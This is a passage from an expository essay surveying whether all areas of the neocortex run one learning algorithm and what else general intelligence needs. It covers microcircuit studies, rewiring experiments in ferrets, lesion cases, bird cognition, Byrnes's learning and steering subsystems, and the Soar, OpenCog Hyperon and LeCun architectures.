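2. Layer 4 sends signals on to layers 2 and 3.
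3. Layers 2 and 3 exchange signals with layer 5 in a loop.
4. Layer 5 sends signals to layer 6 and to regions beneath the cortex.

The loops allow the circuit to amplify a faint signal, while the inhibitory neurons stop the activity from growing out of control.

The "canonical" microcircuit diagram is less general than its name suggests. Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a "canonical" agranular cortical microcircuit*, point out that it comes largely from the primary visual cortex (V1), mostly in cats and monkeys. Even the two most thorough studies of cat V1 disagree about which layers excite each other in a loop. V1 is also an extreme case, with the densest neurons and the most clearly separated layers in the cortex.

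Beul and Hilgetag therefore reviewed research on frontal areas of the rodent brain that have no distinct layer 4. They drew partly on an experiment in which researchers used light to activate inhibitory neurons in three areas of mouse cortex. In V1, neurons in each layer inhibited neurons in the others. In the touch area, the researchers found no inhibition between the upper layers and the deepest ones, and in the motor area they found almost none between any layers. Inhibition within each layer was similar in all three areas.

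This looks like evidence against a single circuit, but excitatory connections still linked the upper and lower layers of the frontal areas. The circuit that Beul and Hilgetag drew for these areas closely resembles the earliest, simplest version of the canonical diagram, and they think it could amplify and regulate signals in much the same way. So how uniform the neocortex looks depends on how much detail the diagram includes, and we can't determine from anatomy alone which details matter to the algorithm.

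### Sending visual signals to auditory cortex

A more direct approach is to give an area of cortex different input and see what it learns. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues did this with newborn ferrets, whose optic nerve fibres are still growing. They removed some of the fibres' usual targets and cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus. Some of the fibres grew into the auditory thalamus, which then passed visual signals to A1, the primary auditory cortex.

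Neurons in A1 began to respond to light. Some preferred lines at a particular angle, as neurons in V1 do, and neurons with similar preferences formed clusters. In a later experiment, ferrets that received a flash of light through this pathway behaved as if they had seen it rather than heard it. In *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit*, Bennett (2020) takes this result to suggest that the two areas differ only in their input.

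Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) give three reasons for caution in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, a companion to their essay in *Science*.

1. The experiments involved only primary sensory areas, which might share a method of recognising patterns that frontal areas lack.
2. The rewired A1 kept some of its original properties. Its anatomy changed only partly, and the animals' new visual system had defects.
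3. The experimenters did not connect the eyes to A1 directly. They relied on growing fibres following chemical signals that visual and auditory areas share, and the prefrontal cortex may not provide the same signals.

The first reason matters most because it limits how far anyone can generalise from the result. The second is less damaging, since a supporter of uniformity would expect A1 to see imperfectly if it had the right algorithm but settings suited to sound. Marcus and colleagues add that they knew of no successful attempt to send visual input to an area as different as the prefrontal cortex. They treat this as indirect evidence against uniformity, but it is weak because perhaps nobody has managed to guide the fibres there.

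People blind from birth provide a natural version of the experiment. As Kurzweil noted, their V1 helps process language. That is a bigger change of role than from hearing to sight, because understanding a sentence isn't a primary sensory task, so the finding partly answers the first reason for caution. However, it doesn't show what V1 contributes. Other areas might process the grammar and use V1 for something simpler, such as storing or comparing patterns.

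### One pattern of activity across the layers

More recent evidence comes from the brain's electrical rhythms. Mendoza-Halliday, Major and colleagues (2024), in *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power*, lowered thin probes into 14 cortical areas of five macaque monkeys, from V1 to the prefrontal cortex. Each probe had up to 32 contacts at different depths, and each contact recorded the local field potential, the combined electrical signal from many nearby cells. For each frequency, the researchers compared the signal's strength at each depth with its maximum across the contacts.

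Fast gamma waves, at 50 to 150 cycles per second, were strongest in layers 2 and 3. Slower alpha-beta waves, at 10 to 30 cycles per second, were strongest in layers 5 and 6. The two were equally strong at around layer 4. The team checked the depths in several areas by making tiny marks with the probe and later examining the tissue under a microscope. Recordings from marmosets and humans showed much the same pattern, but those from mice matched less well.

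"Ubiquitous" slightly overstates how common the pattern is. The researchers identified it by eye in 61% of the 810 recordings from their six main areas. An automatic method found it in 64%, and a version that could adjust the frequency ranges found it in 81%. Recordings also resembled each other more within an area than between areas, though the differences between areas were small.

Chase Mackey and colleagues challenged the finding in a commentary titled *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power across the primate cortex?* One of their concerns was multiple comparisons. An algorithm that can try many combinations of depths and frequencies is more likely to find one that fits by chance. The original team had tried to guard against this by shuffling the order of the contacts, and the algorithm rarely found the pattern in the shuffled data.

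Major, Abdaltawab and colleagues (2025), including many of the original researchers, replied in the preprint *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif across independent studies* that the pattern also appears in Mackey's own data. According to The Transmitter's *Dispute erupts over universal cortical brain wave claim*, they have since studied more brain regions and made their algorithm better at telling the pattern from noise. They also say that many other laboratories have replicated the result. Mackey told the magazine that the new algorithm has "less of a multiple comparisons problem", which suggests that the criticism improved the method, even if the original claim turns out to be wrong.

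Even if the pattern appears everywhere, it is better evidence that cortical areas exchange signals in the same way than that they learn by the same rule. Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues suggest that the two rhythms might keep signals travelling up the cortical hierarchy separate from those travelling down. Areas could share such a system and still learn in different ways.

### How much do areas differ?

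Marcus and colleagues collected evidence of differences between cortical areas that are easy to miss in a quick look at the tissue. One of the largest is in the number of dendritic spines, the tiny knobs on a neuron's branches where it receives most of its excitatory input. Pyramidal neurons in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines as those in primary visual areas, so each can combine signals from far more sources.

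The mixture of inhibitory neurons differs too. Neuroscientists sort many of these cells by the calcium-binding protein they contain. In V1, about 75% contain parvalbumin, while the largest group in the prefrontal cortex, about 45%, contains calretinin. This difference probably affects how the circuits work, because parvalbumin cells mostly inhibit their neighbours at or near the cell body, while other types act on more distant branches or on other inhibitory cells.

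In motor cortex, layer 4 is so thin that many anatomists consider it absent. The strongest local connections in motor cortex run down from layer 2 to layer 5, whereas in primary sensory areas, prominent connections run up from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3.

Frontal neurons are also more likely than sensory neurons to connect to each other in both directions. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken briefly when used repeatedly, but some in the frontal cortex grow stronger. Together, these properties may help frontal activity continue after a stimulus ends, which would be useful for holding something in mind.

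Some of these differences are stronger evidence against uniformity than others. Having 23 times as many spines is a difference in quantity, and engineers often give some layers of an artificial network far more inputs than others without changing how the network learns. A missing layer or a different main direction of signals is harder to explain this way.

### A set of distinct building blocks

Marcus and colleagues propose that the cortex contains a variety of circuits, each performing a basic operation that the brain can reuse for many purposes. Their table lists ten such operations, with possible mechanisms and locations, as a preliminary guess.

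The visual system performs **rapid perceptual classification**. Some neurons detect a feature, such as an edge, in one small part of the scene. Others pool these signals, so they respond to the feature wherever it appears within a larger region. The circuit also adjusts for contrast by dividing each neuron's response by the total activity around it. If two neurons receive signals of 10 and 20 in dim light, their adjusted responses are 1/3 and 2/3. In light ten times as bright, the signals are 100 and 200, but the adjusted responses are the same, so an object can look much the same in both conditions.

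In the prefrontal cortex, neurons that excite each other can support working memory by keeping a pattern of activity going after the input that started it has stopped. This requires strong loops, whereas in a circuit that classifies a rapidly changing scene, activity from the last image needs to fade quickly.

**Variable binding**, in the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia. This means attaching a particular item to a role, such as "dog" to the subject of a sentence. A brain that only registered which words were present could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". In one proposed solution, the brain represents roles and items as vectors, or lists of numbers, and combines them with an operation written ⊗. The two sentences then have different representations:

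- dog bites man: (subject ⊗ dog) + (object ⊗ man)
- man bites dog: (subject ⊗ man) + (object ⊗ dog)

The same wiring would work for a cat, or for any other item the brain can represent as a vector. Marcus and colleagues say it is unclear whether the brain contains the precise connections this would need. They also list other possible mechanisms, including one in which activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex works like an address that the basal ganglia use to select which other part to store or update.

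Marcus and colleagues' proposal allows for some uniformity. The table lists some operations as common across many cortical areas, such as controlling how strongly neurons respond and where signals go. They also accept that columns and cell shapes may be much the same everywhere. They suggest that molecular tags on the neurons could guide the final stage of wiring, so two areas might look alike under a microscope and still have different connections.

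Evolution often produces variety by duplicating a structure and then modifying the copies. In his email to Karnofsky, Marblestone compared cortical areas to hands and feet, which develop through related but meaningfully different genetic programs.

Bennett offers an evolutionary argument for the other side. The human neocortex has almost tripled in size over the last three million years, which he thinks was probably too fast for new circuits to evolve. This argument may rule out circuits unique to humans, but it does little to weaken the building-block proposal, because the differences between visual and motor cortex are much older and also exist in mice. Bennett himself accepts that frontal and sensory areas differ considerably, and limits his own theory to sensory cortex.

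### One algorithm with different settings

The fullest reply comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. In *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* (2020), he goes through all ten operations and tries to show that one algorithm could perform them. He imagines that the neocortex builds many small predictive models and joins compatible ones. To understand "You jump", for example, it would combine a model of "you" that predicts a noun, a model of "jump" that predicts a verb, and a third model that predicts a noun followed by a verb.

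This shows how one algorithm might handle variable binding, but Byrnes did not build a program to test it. He has since added a warning that the post contains "a number of mistakes and confusions". His answer on decision-making also relies on the basal ganglia to learn from reward, so even if it is right, the neocortex would not perform all ten operations alone.

Byrnes's later argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the details of the algorithm. *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026) accepts that cortical areas differ in important ways but compares these differences to the choices engineers make when they train a neural network.

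- **Hyperparameters** are settings such as how fast the network learns or how many units each layer has.
- **The loss function** measures the error that training should reduce.
- **The architecture** determines which parts of the network connect to which.

Engineers have trained transformer networks to produce text, images, music and commands for robots. By analogy, a prefrontal neuron with many more spines than a V1 neuron could still learn by the same rule. Hawkins makes a similar point. A post on his company's forum, *Evolution of the neocortex*, quotes him as writing that a common algorithm "doesn't mean there are no variations".

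Byrnes also argues from how gradually cortical tissue changes between areas. Some older parts of the cortex have three layers and the neocortex mostly has six, but intermediate forms connect them with no sharp break. He would expect this if the cortex ran one algorithm with gradually changing settings. If the two kinds of cortex ran completely different algorithms, the intermediate forms would have to run something halfway between them, and a program halfway between one that sorts lists and one that solves logic puzzles would probably do neither job.

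This is a good argument against a sharp division, but it doesn't rule out a mixture. Two distinct circuits could exist side by side in proportions that vary by location, with 90% of one and 10% of the other in one place and half of each in another. The tissue would then change smoothly even though it contained two algorithms, and each circuit would work everywhere.

Marblestone has moved some way towards Byrnes's position. Two years after he and Marcus proposed their building blocks, he told Karnofsky that he was developing a different view, in which the brain has at least one very powerful learning rule and trains different circuits to reduce different kinds of error. He still thought the brain as a whole might use 20 or 30 basic processes.

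### Does the cortex have to learn everything from scratch?

Byrnes connects uniformity to the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. He means that its output is no more useful than chance at first and becomes useful only through learning during the individual's life. He thinks this is true of more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the hippocampus and cerebellum, but not the brainstem or hypothalamus.

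A cortex that learns from scratch would not be a blank slate, because genes would still provide its learning rules, settings and large-scale wiring. Byrnes argues that uniformity implies learning from scratch, since he sees no other way for one algorithm to end up doing such different jobs. He notes that the reverse doesn't follow, because a cortex with 50,000 completely different learning algorithms could still learn from scratch.

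Newborn babies provide some evidence. Byrnes cites researchers who argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. But he admits that studies of babies are hard to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, or stick out their own tongues in response to anything interesting. Even a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn.

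His other evidence comes from tiny granule cells, which are common in the cerebellum and in layer 4 of many cortical areas. They seem to combine nearby inputs more or less at random. If so, the meaning of each signal isn't fixed in advance, and the neurons that receive it have to learn how to use it. Byrnes is less sure that the connections are random in mammals than in fruit flies, where genetically identical individuals have different wiring in a similar structure.

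Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would reject this account because they think evolution equipped the cortex with specialised abilities. Other researchers compare the newborn cortex to a network that evolution has already trained. Both views could be compatible with a common learning rule, so Byrnes could be right about uniformity even if he is wrong about learning from scratch.

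### How could researchers tell settings from algorithms?

The idea of "settings" can make uniformity impossible to disprove. Suppose *A* and *B* are the outputs of two unrelated algorithms, and *k* is a setting between 0 and 1. The formula

output = (1 − *k*) × *A* + *k* × *B*

describes a single algorithm that behaves exactly like the first when *k* = 0 and exactly like the second when *k* = 1. With enough settings like this, anyone could call any two algorithms the same. The uniformity claim therefore only has content if its supporters limit which settings may vary.

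Byrnes says that someone who fully understood one area of the neocortex would be well on the way to understanding any other. Researchers could test this by building an accurate simulation of V1 and trying to turn it into one of prefrontal cortex. They could change the number of neurons, the chance that two types of neuron connect, the speed of learning, the inputs and the training signals. If those changes were enough, the areas would differ only in their settings. If they had to add an operation that V1 doesn't have in any form, such as using one group of neurons as an address for another, Marcus and colleagues would have the better case.

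Experiments on living tissue could look for the same difference. One could compare how synapses between the same two types of neuron change in V1 and in prefrontal cortex. If the two areas share a learning rule, the changes may be faster or larger in one, but the same signals should cause them in both. Another experiment could send visual input to the prefrontal cortex of a young animal. If the area had the right algorithm with unsuitable settings, it should learn to process images, but slowly or imprecisely. If it lacked a necessary operation, some visual abilities should never appear, however much experience the animal had.

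Marblestone observed in 2016 that there were no detailed wiring maps spanning several areas of cortex. Mapping has improved since then, and *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (Granier, Wilmes and colleagues, 2026) describes three large electron microscope reconstructions: a column of mouse touch cortex, a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex that spans several areas, and a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex.

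The new maps and related recordings show that signals follow several routes at once, rather than simply passing from one layer to the next as in the traditional diagram. Layer 4 has strong connections directly to layer 5, some layer 5 cells send signals back up to layers 2 and 3, and the thalamus can activate layer 5 without going through layer 4. The maps also show that neurons close enough to connect often don't, because each type of cell connects to particular types of partner. A standard set of partners could be the repeating circuit that supporters of uniformity are looking for, but this selectivity also shows how two areas that look alike could be wired differently.

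Granier and colleagues favour a repeated plan. They propose that a few tables, listing which cell types connect to which, could describe most of the wiring within and between areas. Such tables would also save a great deal of genetic information. Their example has 10 areas, 10 cell types and 100 neurons of each type in each area. A list of every possible connection between individual neurons would need 100 million bits. Listing connections between cell types separately for each pair of areas takes 20,000 bits, and using just four standard tables takes about 1,000. (These totals follow from the paper's formulas, although the paper prints larger ones.)

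They then tested whether a computer could discover a useful table by trial and error. Their program started with two types of artificial neuron and two types of connection. It tried different wiring plans, trained a small network with each, kept the best plan and changed it at random. Eventually it found a circuit that performs backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks. Backpropagation calculates how much each connection contributed to an error. A larger network with the same wiring plan reached 96% accuracy on a simple classification task.

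So a small wiring plan, repeated from area to area, can be enough to produce a powerful learning algorithm. But the researchers made the search much easier by supplying neurons and connections that they already knew could perform backpropagation. They also arranged the areas in a strict hierarchy, while the mouse cortex, according to a study they cite, is only 19% of the way from a random arrangement to a perfectly hierarchical one.

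None of the three reconstructions comes from frontal cortex, so they can't show whether frontal cortex differs from sensory cortex in its settings or in its algorithm. Haueis and Margulies also consider it an open question whether all mammals have the same canonical microcircuit.

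## Does general intelligence need more than a neocortex?

Even if every area of the neocortex runs the same learning algorithm, a machine modeled only on the neocortex might lack something general intelligence requires. Hawkins thinks it would lack very little. In 2004 he wrote that he wanted to build intelligent machines, not artificial humans, and that a machine could be intelligent without hunger, a pulse or emotions. He gave the thalamus and hippocampus important supporting roles but set aside most other parts of the brain.

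In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, Jeff Hawkins compared the neocortex to a map, which can show a traveller how to reach a town but can't make anyone want to go there. He argued that the neocortex learns a model of the world while older parts of the brain supply the drives, so engineers could leave out the older parts and give a machine whatever goals they liked.

Hawkins claims that an artificial neocortex would be intelligent, because he defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. He doesn't claim that it would do anything useful by itself. Most definitions of AGI also require a system to solve problems, which means choosing what to do. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes a design by Hawkins's own team that allows for this by adding a motor system, which stands in for processing below the cortex.

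### Why a model of the world can't choose

Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that goals are separate from intelligence, but he thinks the part that supplies them is much harder to design than Hawkins suggests. He argues that a learner starting from scratch contains nothing that makes friendship good and lion attacks bad, rather than the other way round, so something outside the learner has to provide those values.

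A small calculation shows why. Suppose a rescue robot has learned that turning left will lead it to a survivor with a probability of 0.9, and turning right with a probability of 0.2. To choose between them, it also needs a number for how good each outcome is. In general, it can pick the action *a* with the highest total of

P(outcome | *a*) × R(outcome)

over all the possible outcomes, where R is the reward. If reaching the survivor is worth +1 and missing them is worth 0, left scores 0.9 and right scores 0.2, so the robot turns left. If reaching the survivor is worth −1, the scores are −0.9 and −0.2, and the robot turns right. Its model of the building is equally accurate in both cases.

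A system can get around this by predicting what a competent person would do next and then doing it, without giving any outcome a value. Its preferences then come from the people it imitates, and language models get much of their behaviour this way. But someone still has to choose which people to imitate, and imitation offers less guidance in situations nobody has faced before. Byrnes's argument therefore shows that preferences must come from outside the model of the world, but not that they must come from a separate reward system.

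### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes (2026) builds on his claim that most of the brain learns from scratch. He calls the parts that learn this way the **learning subsystem**, which includes the amygdala and most of the basal ganglia as well as the cortex. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the **steering subsystem**. Genes specify most of its circuits, and it sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals.

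This would explain how similar learning algorithms can produce very different animals. A squirrel's brainstem might send a reward signal when the squirrel buries a nut, while a person's might send one when the person gains social status. Byrnes admits that this example is oversimplified.

The steering subsystem also needs its own sensory processing. Mice run away from a dark shape that expands overhead, because it may be a bird of prey. Genes can't connect this reaction to the visual cortex, because no one can predict which cortical neurons, if any, will learn to represent an approaching bird. The reaction depends on the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that processes vision without having to learn how. Byrnes therefore rejects the view that having two visual systems is a sign of clumsy evolution.

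In Byrnes's account, both subsystems are ancient and both have grown. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had a pallium, the outer part of the forebrain that became the neocortex in mammals. His division sounds like the old "triune brain" theory, but he calls that theory, in which evolution added a mammalian neocortex on top of a reptilian brain, "rubbish".

Marblestone supports this picture in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. He cites a 2023 map of the mouse brain in which the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contained a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types. One would expect this if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there and left the cortex to learn. But these regions also control breathing, body temperature, hormones and many reflexes, which might require a wide variety of cells even if Byrnes were wrong about learning.

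Songbirds provide more specific evidence. A young bird memorises an adult's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came out closer to the memorised song than expected. These error signals weaken when the bird sings to a potential mate. The reward therefore depends on a comparison inside the bird's brain and on its social situation, as well as on events in the outside world. That fits Byrnes's theory, although Marblestone says much of the detailed anatomy remains untested.

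### Following one decision

It is hard to see how hardwired circuits could make someone worry about owing money to a loan shark, because those circuits have no concept of debt. Byrnes raised this problem in an earlier essay, *My computational framework for the brain*, and has since revised his answer. He now proposes that the learning subsystem contains hundreds or thousands of circuits called thought assessors. Each learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the one for tears, goosebumps or a sweet taste.

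Take someone deciding whether to go to the gym or to a café.

1. The cortex produces a thought, "I'm going to the gym". What the person can see and what they already know limit the thoughts available. Someone in Boston can't sincerely think that they are scuba-diving off Madagascar.
2. The thought assessors turn this thought into a list of predictions, such as tired muscles soon and nothing sweet to eat. One of them predicts the thought's valence, meaning how good or bad it is overall.
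3. The hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions with their own information about hunger, pain and temperature. They can accept the predicted valence or override it. In this case the person is hungry, so the valence falls.
4. The low valence weakens the thought, and the cortex produces another, "I'm going to the café".
5. The assessors predict a sweet taste. This thought gets a higher valence, lasts longer and starts to control the person's movements.
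6. At the café, the actual taste provides a training signal. If the cake is stale, the assessors will predict less pleasure next time.

The person compares the two plans one at a time because, in Byrnes's view, each thought involves a pattern of activity across most of the cortex, and two such patterns would interfere. Recordings from rats give some support. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, activity in its hippocampus represents first one path and then the other.

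A planner also has to value steps that aren't rewarding in themselves. Byrnes imagines a robot building a colony on Mars. The colony needs an oxygen machine, the machine needs a gear and the gear needs a lubricant, but the simple program that calculates the robot's rewards contains nothing about lubricants. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in AI, can solve this by passing value backwards along the chain. After each step, the program updates its estimate V of how good a situation is:

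new V(now) = old V(now) + α × [*r* + γ × V(next) − old V(now)]

Here *r* is any reward received on the way, α sets the learning speed, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a finished colony is worth 10 and γ is 0.9. With enough experience, the value of having the machine settles at 9, the gear at 8.1 and the lubricant at 7.29. The robot will then look for lubricant even though nobody told it that lubricant was good. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, and the responses of some dopamine neurons closely match it.

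### Which drives would a machine need?

Hawkins's case for leaving out the older brain is strongest for drives like hunger and fear of spiders. Byrnes agrees that a machine could be generally intelligent without these drives and without social instincts such as guilt and compassion. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of those instincts but can understand the world well and make plans.

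He thinks a few drives, such as curiosity, may be essential, at least at the start. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull before scoring any points, so a program that learns only from its score has almost nothing to learn from. Researchers made progress by also rewarding programs for reaching unfamiliar situations.

Curiosity alone may not be enough, because a system could satisfy it forever by finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. Human newborns seem to have brainstem circuits that direct their attention to faces and speech. Byrnes expects a machine to need something similar to make it learn about people, language and technology. Once it knew enough, the engineers could probably switch off the curiosity drive, because the machine would have learned that seeking information helps it reach its other goals.

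This part of the theory is less certain than the argument about rewards, and Byrnes marks each item on his list of essential drives with a question mark. Engineers can also choose a machine's training data, so a system that receives a library of human writing doesn't need an instinct to pay attention to language.

### What happens when other parts of the brain are missing

Janacsek argues in *Subcortical cognition* that research on language, mathematics and other higher abilities has concentrated on the cortex, while research on the structures below it has often looked at functions other than thinking. Clinicians likewise tend to notice the movement problems in diseases of the basal ganglia and cerebellum more than the mental ones. Studying people with damage to these regions tests more directly what the brain outside the cortex contributes to thinking.

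**Hippocampus.** In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, although his IQ score was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. He could still learn some skills. Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, and he improved over three days without remembering having done it before.

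This seems to show that someone can reason well without a hippocampus but can't build up new knowledge, though a later study complicates the claim about knowledge. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampi were damaged at birth or in childhood. They could not reliably remember what had happened that day, but they had attended ordinary schools and learned to speak, read and recall facts at a low-average to average level. The surviving cortex around the hippocampus may have learned facts through repetition.

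An engineer who wanted to copy the hippocampus would be copying a structure whose function neuroscientists don't yet fully understand. *Noncanonical circuits, states, and computations of the hippocampus* (Farrell and Soltesz, 2025) notes that most theories rest on one classic circuit that helps turn information into a form the brain can store, and draws attention to areas outside that circuit.

**Basal ganglia.** The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* describes the striatum as the input layer of the basal ganglia. The striatum receives signals from all over the brain, especially the neocortex. Other parts of the basal ganglia send signals back to the cortex through the thalamus. In the standard account, these loops suppress most possible actions and release one.

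In 2010, Alexxai Kravitz and colleagues tested this in mice by activating two sets of neurons in the striatum with light. Activating one set made the mice move more, while activating the other made them freeze and move slowly, much as in Parkinson's disease.

In 1989, Dominique Laplane and colleagues described eight patients with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides. Some could spend hours doing nothing, even though they could move almost normally and did well on intelligence tests. They became active when someone else prompted them. These patients seem to have kept most of their knowledge and reasoning but lost much of their ability to start using them, as we would expect from Byrnes's account. The result also fits Hawkins's map, since the patients could still think when another person supplied the goal.

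**Cerebellum.** The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, but a person born without one can have only mild mental impairment. In 2015 Feng Yu and colleagues reported such a case, a 24-year-old woman in China. She had not spoken clearly until she was six or walked by herself until she was seven, and as an adult she had moderate problems with movement.

Her brain had developed without a cerebellum, so other regions may have taken over some of its work. Adults who suffer damage to the cerebellum often have trouble with planning, word-finding and spatial reasoning. So the cerebellum probably helps with thought, but the woman's case is good evidence that general intelligence can develop without it.

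These cases show which parts a human brain needs, but a machine might provide the same functions differently. An ordinary database can keep a record of yesterday's events without resembling a hippocampus. The evidence therefore supports giving a machine lasting memory and some way of selecting actions, but it doesn't show that engineers need to copy the brain structures that do these jobs in people.

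### Birds and the necessity claim

Birds have a pallium but no six-layered neocortex. Much of their pallium consists of clusters of neurons, which is partly why scientists long assumed that birds acted mainly on instinct.

Research on crows and parrots has since made that view hard to defend. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, and some have joined short pieces into a longer tool to reach food. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught ravens to open a box with a stone. The ravens later passed up a small immediate reward to choose the stone from a set of objects, and kept it for up to 17 hours until the researchers brought back the box. They performed about as well with tokens they could exchange for food.

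Not everyone accepts that the ravens were planning. Johan Lind showed in 2018 that a fairly simple learning program, which assigns value to objects that have led to rewards, could produce similar results. This weakens the claim that ravens imagine the future, but not the evidence that they can learn and solve unfamiliar problems without a neocortex.

Their neuron counts help explain how they manage it. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found in 2016 that parrots and crows pack neurons into the forebrain much more tightly than primates do. A large macaw has about as many neurons in its pallium as a macaque monkey has in its cortex, despite having a far smaller brain.

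Byrnes instead uses the share of brain volume taken up by the telencephalon, which consists mostly of the cortex (or pallium) and the striatum. It is 87% in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. He concludes that flexible behaviour needs a very large learning subsystem. The pattern is suggestive, but six kinds of animal are too few to separate the effect of brain proportions from that of neuron numbers, body size or way of life.

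If the necessity claim means that general intelligence requires six layers arranged in columns, birds are strong evidence against it. They are not conclusive evidence, because no crow's intelligence is as broad as a human's. A supporter could also answer that the bird pallium is a neocortex in a different shape. Byrnes has called the two functionally equivalent, and in 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues found that nerve fibres in parts of the pigeon and owl pallium run at right angles to each other, resembling cortical layers and columns.

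Three papers published in *Science* in February 2025 examined whether birds and mammals inherited these circuits or evolved them separately. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared developing brains in chickens, mice and geckos. The excitatory neurons that form the main sensory circuits came from different places and appeared at different times, though the finished circuits were similar. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues measured gene activity in individual chicken cells and found that inhibitory neurons closely matched those of mammals, but many excitatory neurons had diverged.

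Nikolai Hecker and colleagues found more overlap when they used neural networks to compare the DNA sequences that control which genes are active in each type of cell. Neurons in the mesopallium, a region of the bird pallium, were most similar to neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex.

Together, the papers suggest that birds and mammals inherited some of the same cell types but evolved their sensory circuits separately, so the anatomy of the neocortex looks like one solution among several. The similarity of those circuits, in lineages that separated about 320 million years ago, also gives some support to a looser version of the necessity claim. But both lineages inherited a pallium, basal ganglia and a brainstem, so neither is an example of a design without them.

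### Soar and the Common Model of Cognition

AI researchers were designing minds with several components long before they could train large neural networks. They call such a design a cognitive architecture, meaning a set of memories and processes that stays fixed while the knowledge inside it changes. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing Soar, one of the oldest still in use, in the early 1980s.

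Soar has a working memory for the current situation and three long-term memories. Procedural memory holds rules for what to do, semantic memory holds facts, and episodic memory records past situations. Its other parts handle perception, movement, mental imagery and learning from reward.

In a robot that has to fetch a mug, one cycle begins when perception puts "mug on table" into working memory. Every rule that matches the situation fires. Some rules propose actions, such as moving closer or reaching out, and others supply preferences between those actions. A fixed procedure then selects an action, further rules carry it out, and the cycle repeats.

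If the preferences don't settle the choice, Soar reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it, perhaps by predicting what each action would do. A process called chunking then stores the result as a new rule, so the same impasse doesn't occur again.

In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom combined the features that Soar shares with other architectures into what researchers now call the Common Model of Cognition. Its five parts are perception, movement, working memory, procedural memory and declarative memory, which holds facts and experiences. One cycle of the model corresponds to about 50 milliseconds of human thought. Andrea Stocco and colleagues later compared the model with brain scans from about 200 people performing seven kinds of task. It did better than several rival layouts at explaining how brain regions influence one another. But the scans could test only the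 broad arrangement of the parts, which is compatible with many different learning algorithms.

In 2025 Laird and colleagues proposed adding metacognition, the ability to reason about one's own thinking, to the architecture. They argue that this doesn't need a new component, because the system can put descriptions of its own abilities and processes in working memory and reason about them as it does about anything else. The proposal is theoretical, so it doesn't yet show that the architecture can learn a wide range of tasks.

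### Goertzel's OpenCog Hyperon

Soar uses one main process to choose actions, but Goertzel expects general intelligence to need several methods of reasoning and learning that can help each other. His current design, OpenCog Hyperon, stores the knowledge these methods use in a shared network called the Atomspace. The network can hold facts, goals, memories and pieces of programs, and the programs can inspect and rewrite the network, including their own code.

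The design's main methods are a form of logic that handles uncertain statements, an evolutionary search that produces and improves small programs, and neural networks that find patterns. An attention system rates each item's importance so the other methods don't have to search the whole network.

In one cycle, the system first raises the importance of items related to its current goals. It then looks for knowledge of the form "in this context, this procedure will probably achieve this goal". If it finds some, it chooses a procedure, carries it out and updates the probability based on the result. If it finds none, it may use its logic to derive a suitable procedure from other facts, or its evolutionary search to try to create one.

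Goertzel calls this cooperation "cognitive synergy". For example, an evolutionary search might need to test millions of programs, and logic could save time by ruling most of them out. But the methods could also slow each other down or pass on each other's mistakes, so it is hard to judge the design from its parts alone.

Since 2025 Goertzel's group has reported mainly on infrastructure, including MORK, a faster engine for searching and rewriting the Atomspace. Earlier versions of OpenCog struggled with large networks, so speed matters. But a test of cognitive synergy would have to show whether the whole system can learn tasks that its separate methods can't, and a faster engine doesn't show that.

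### LeCun's world model, cost module and actor

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, set out a design in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Unlike Soar and Hyperon, it consists mostly of neural networks. Its six modules are perception, a world model, a cost module, an actor, a short-term memory and a configurator, which adjusts the others for each task.

The cost module does much the same job as Byrnes's steering subsystem, except that it measures how bad a situation is instead of how good. The designers fix one part, the intrinsic cost, which covers things like damage or low battery. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs. Asterisk notes that LeCun's proposal overlaps substantially with Byrnes's view of the brain.

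When the system plans, it works as follows.

1. Perception estimates the current state of the world.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the state that would follow each action.
4. The cost module adds up the intrinsic cost and the critic's estimate over all the predicted states.
5. The actor changes the sequence to reduce the total and repeats the process until it finds a low-cost plan.
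6. The system carries out the first action or first few actions, observes the result and plans again.

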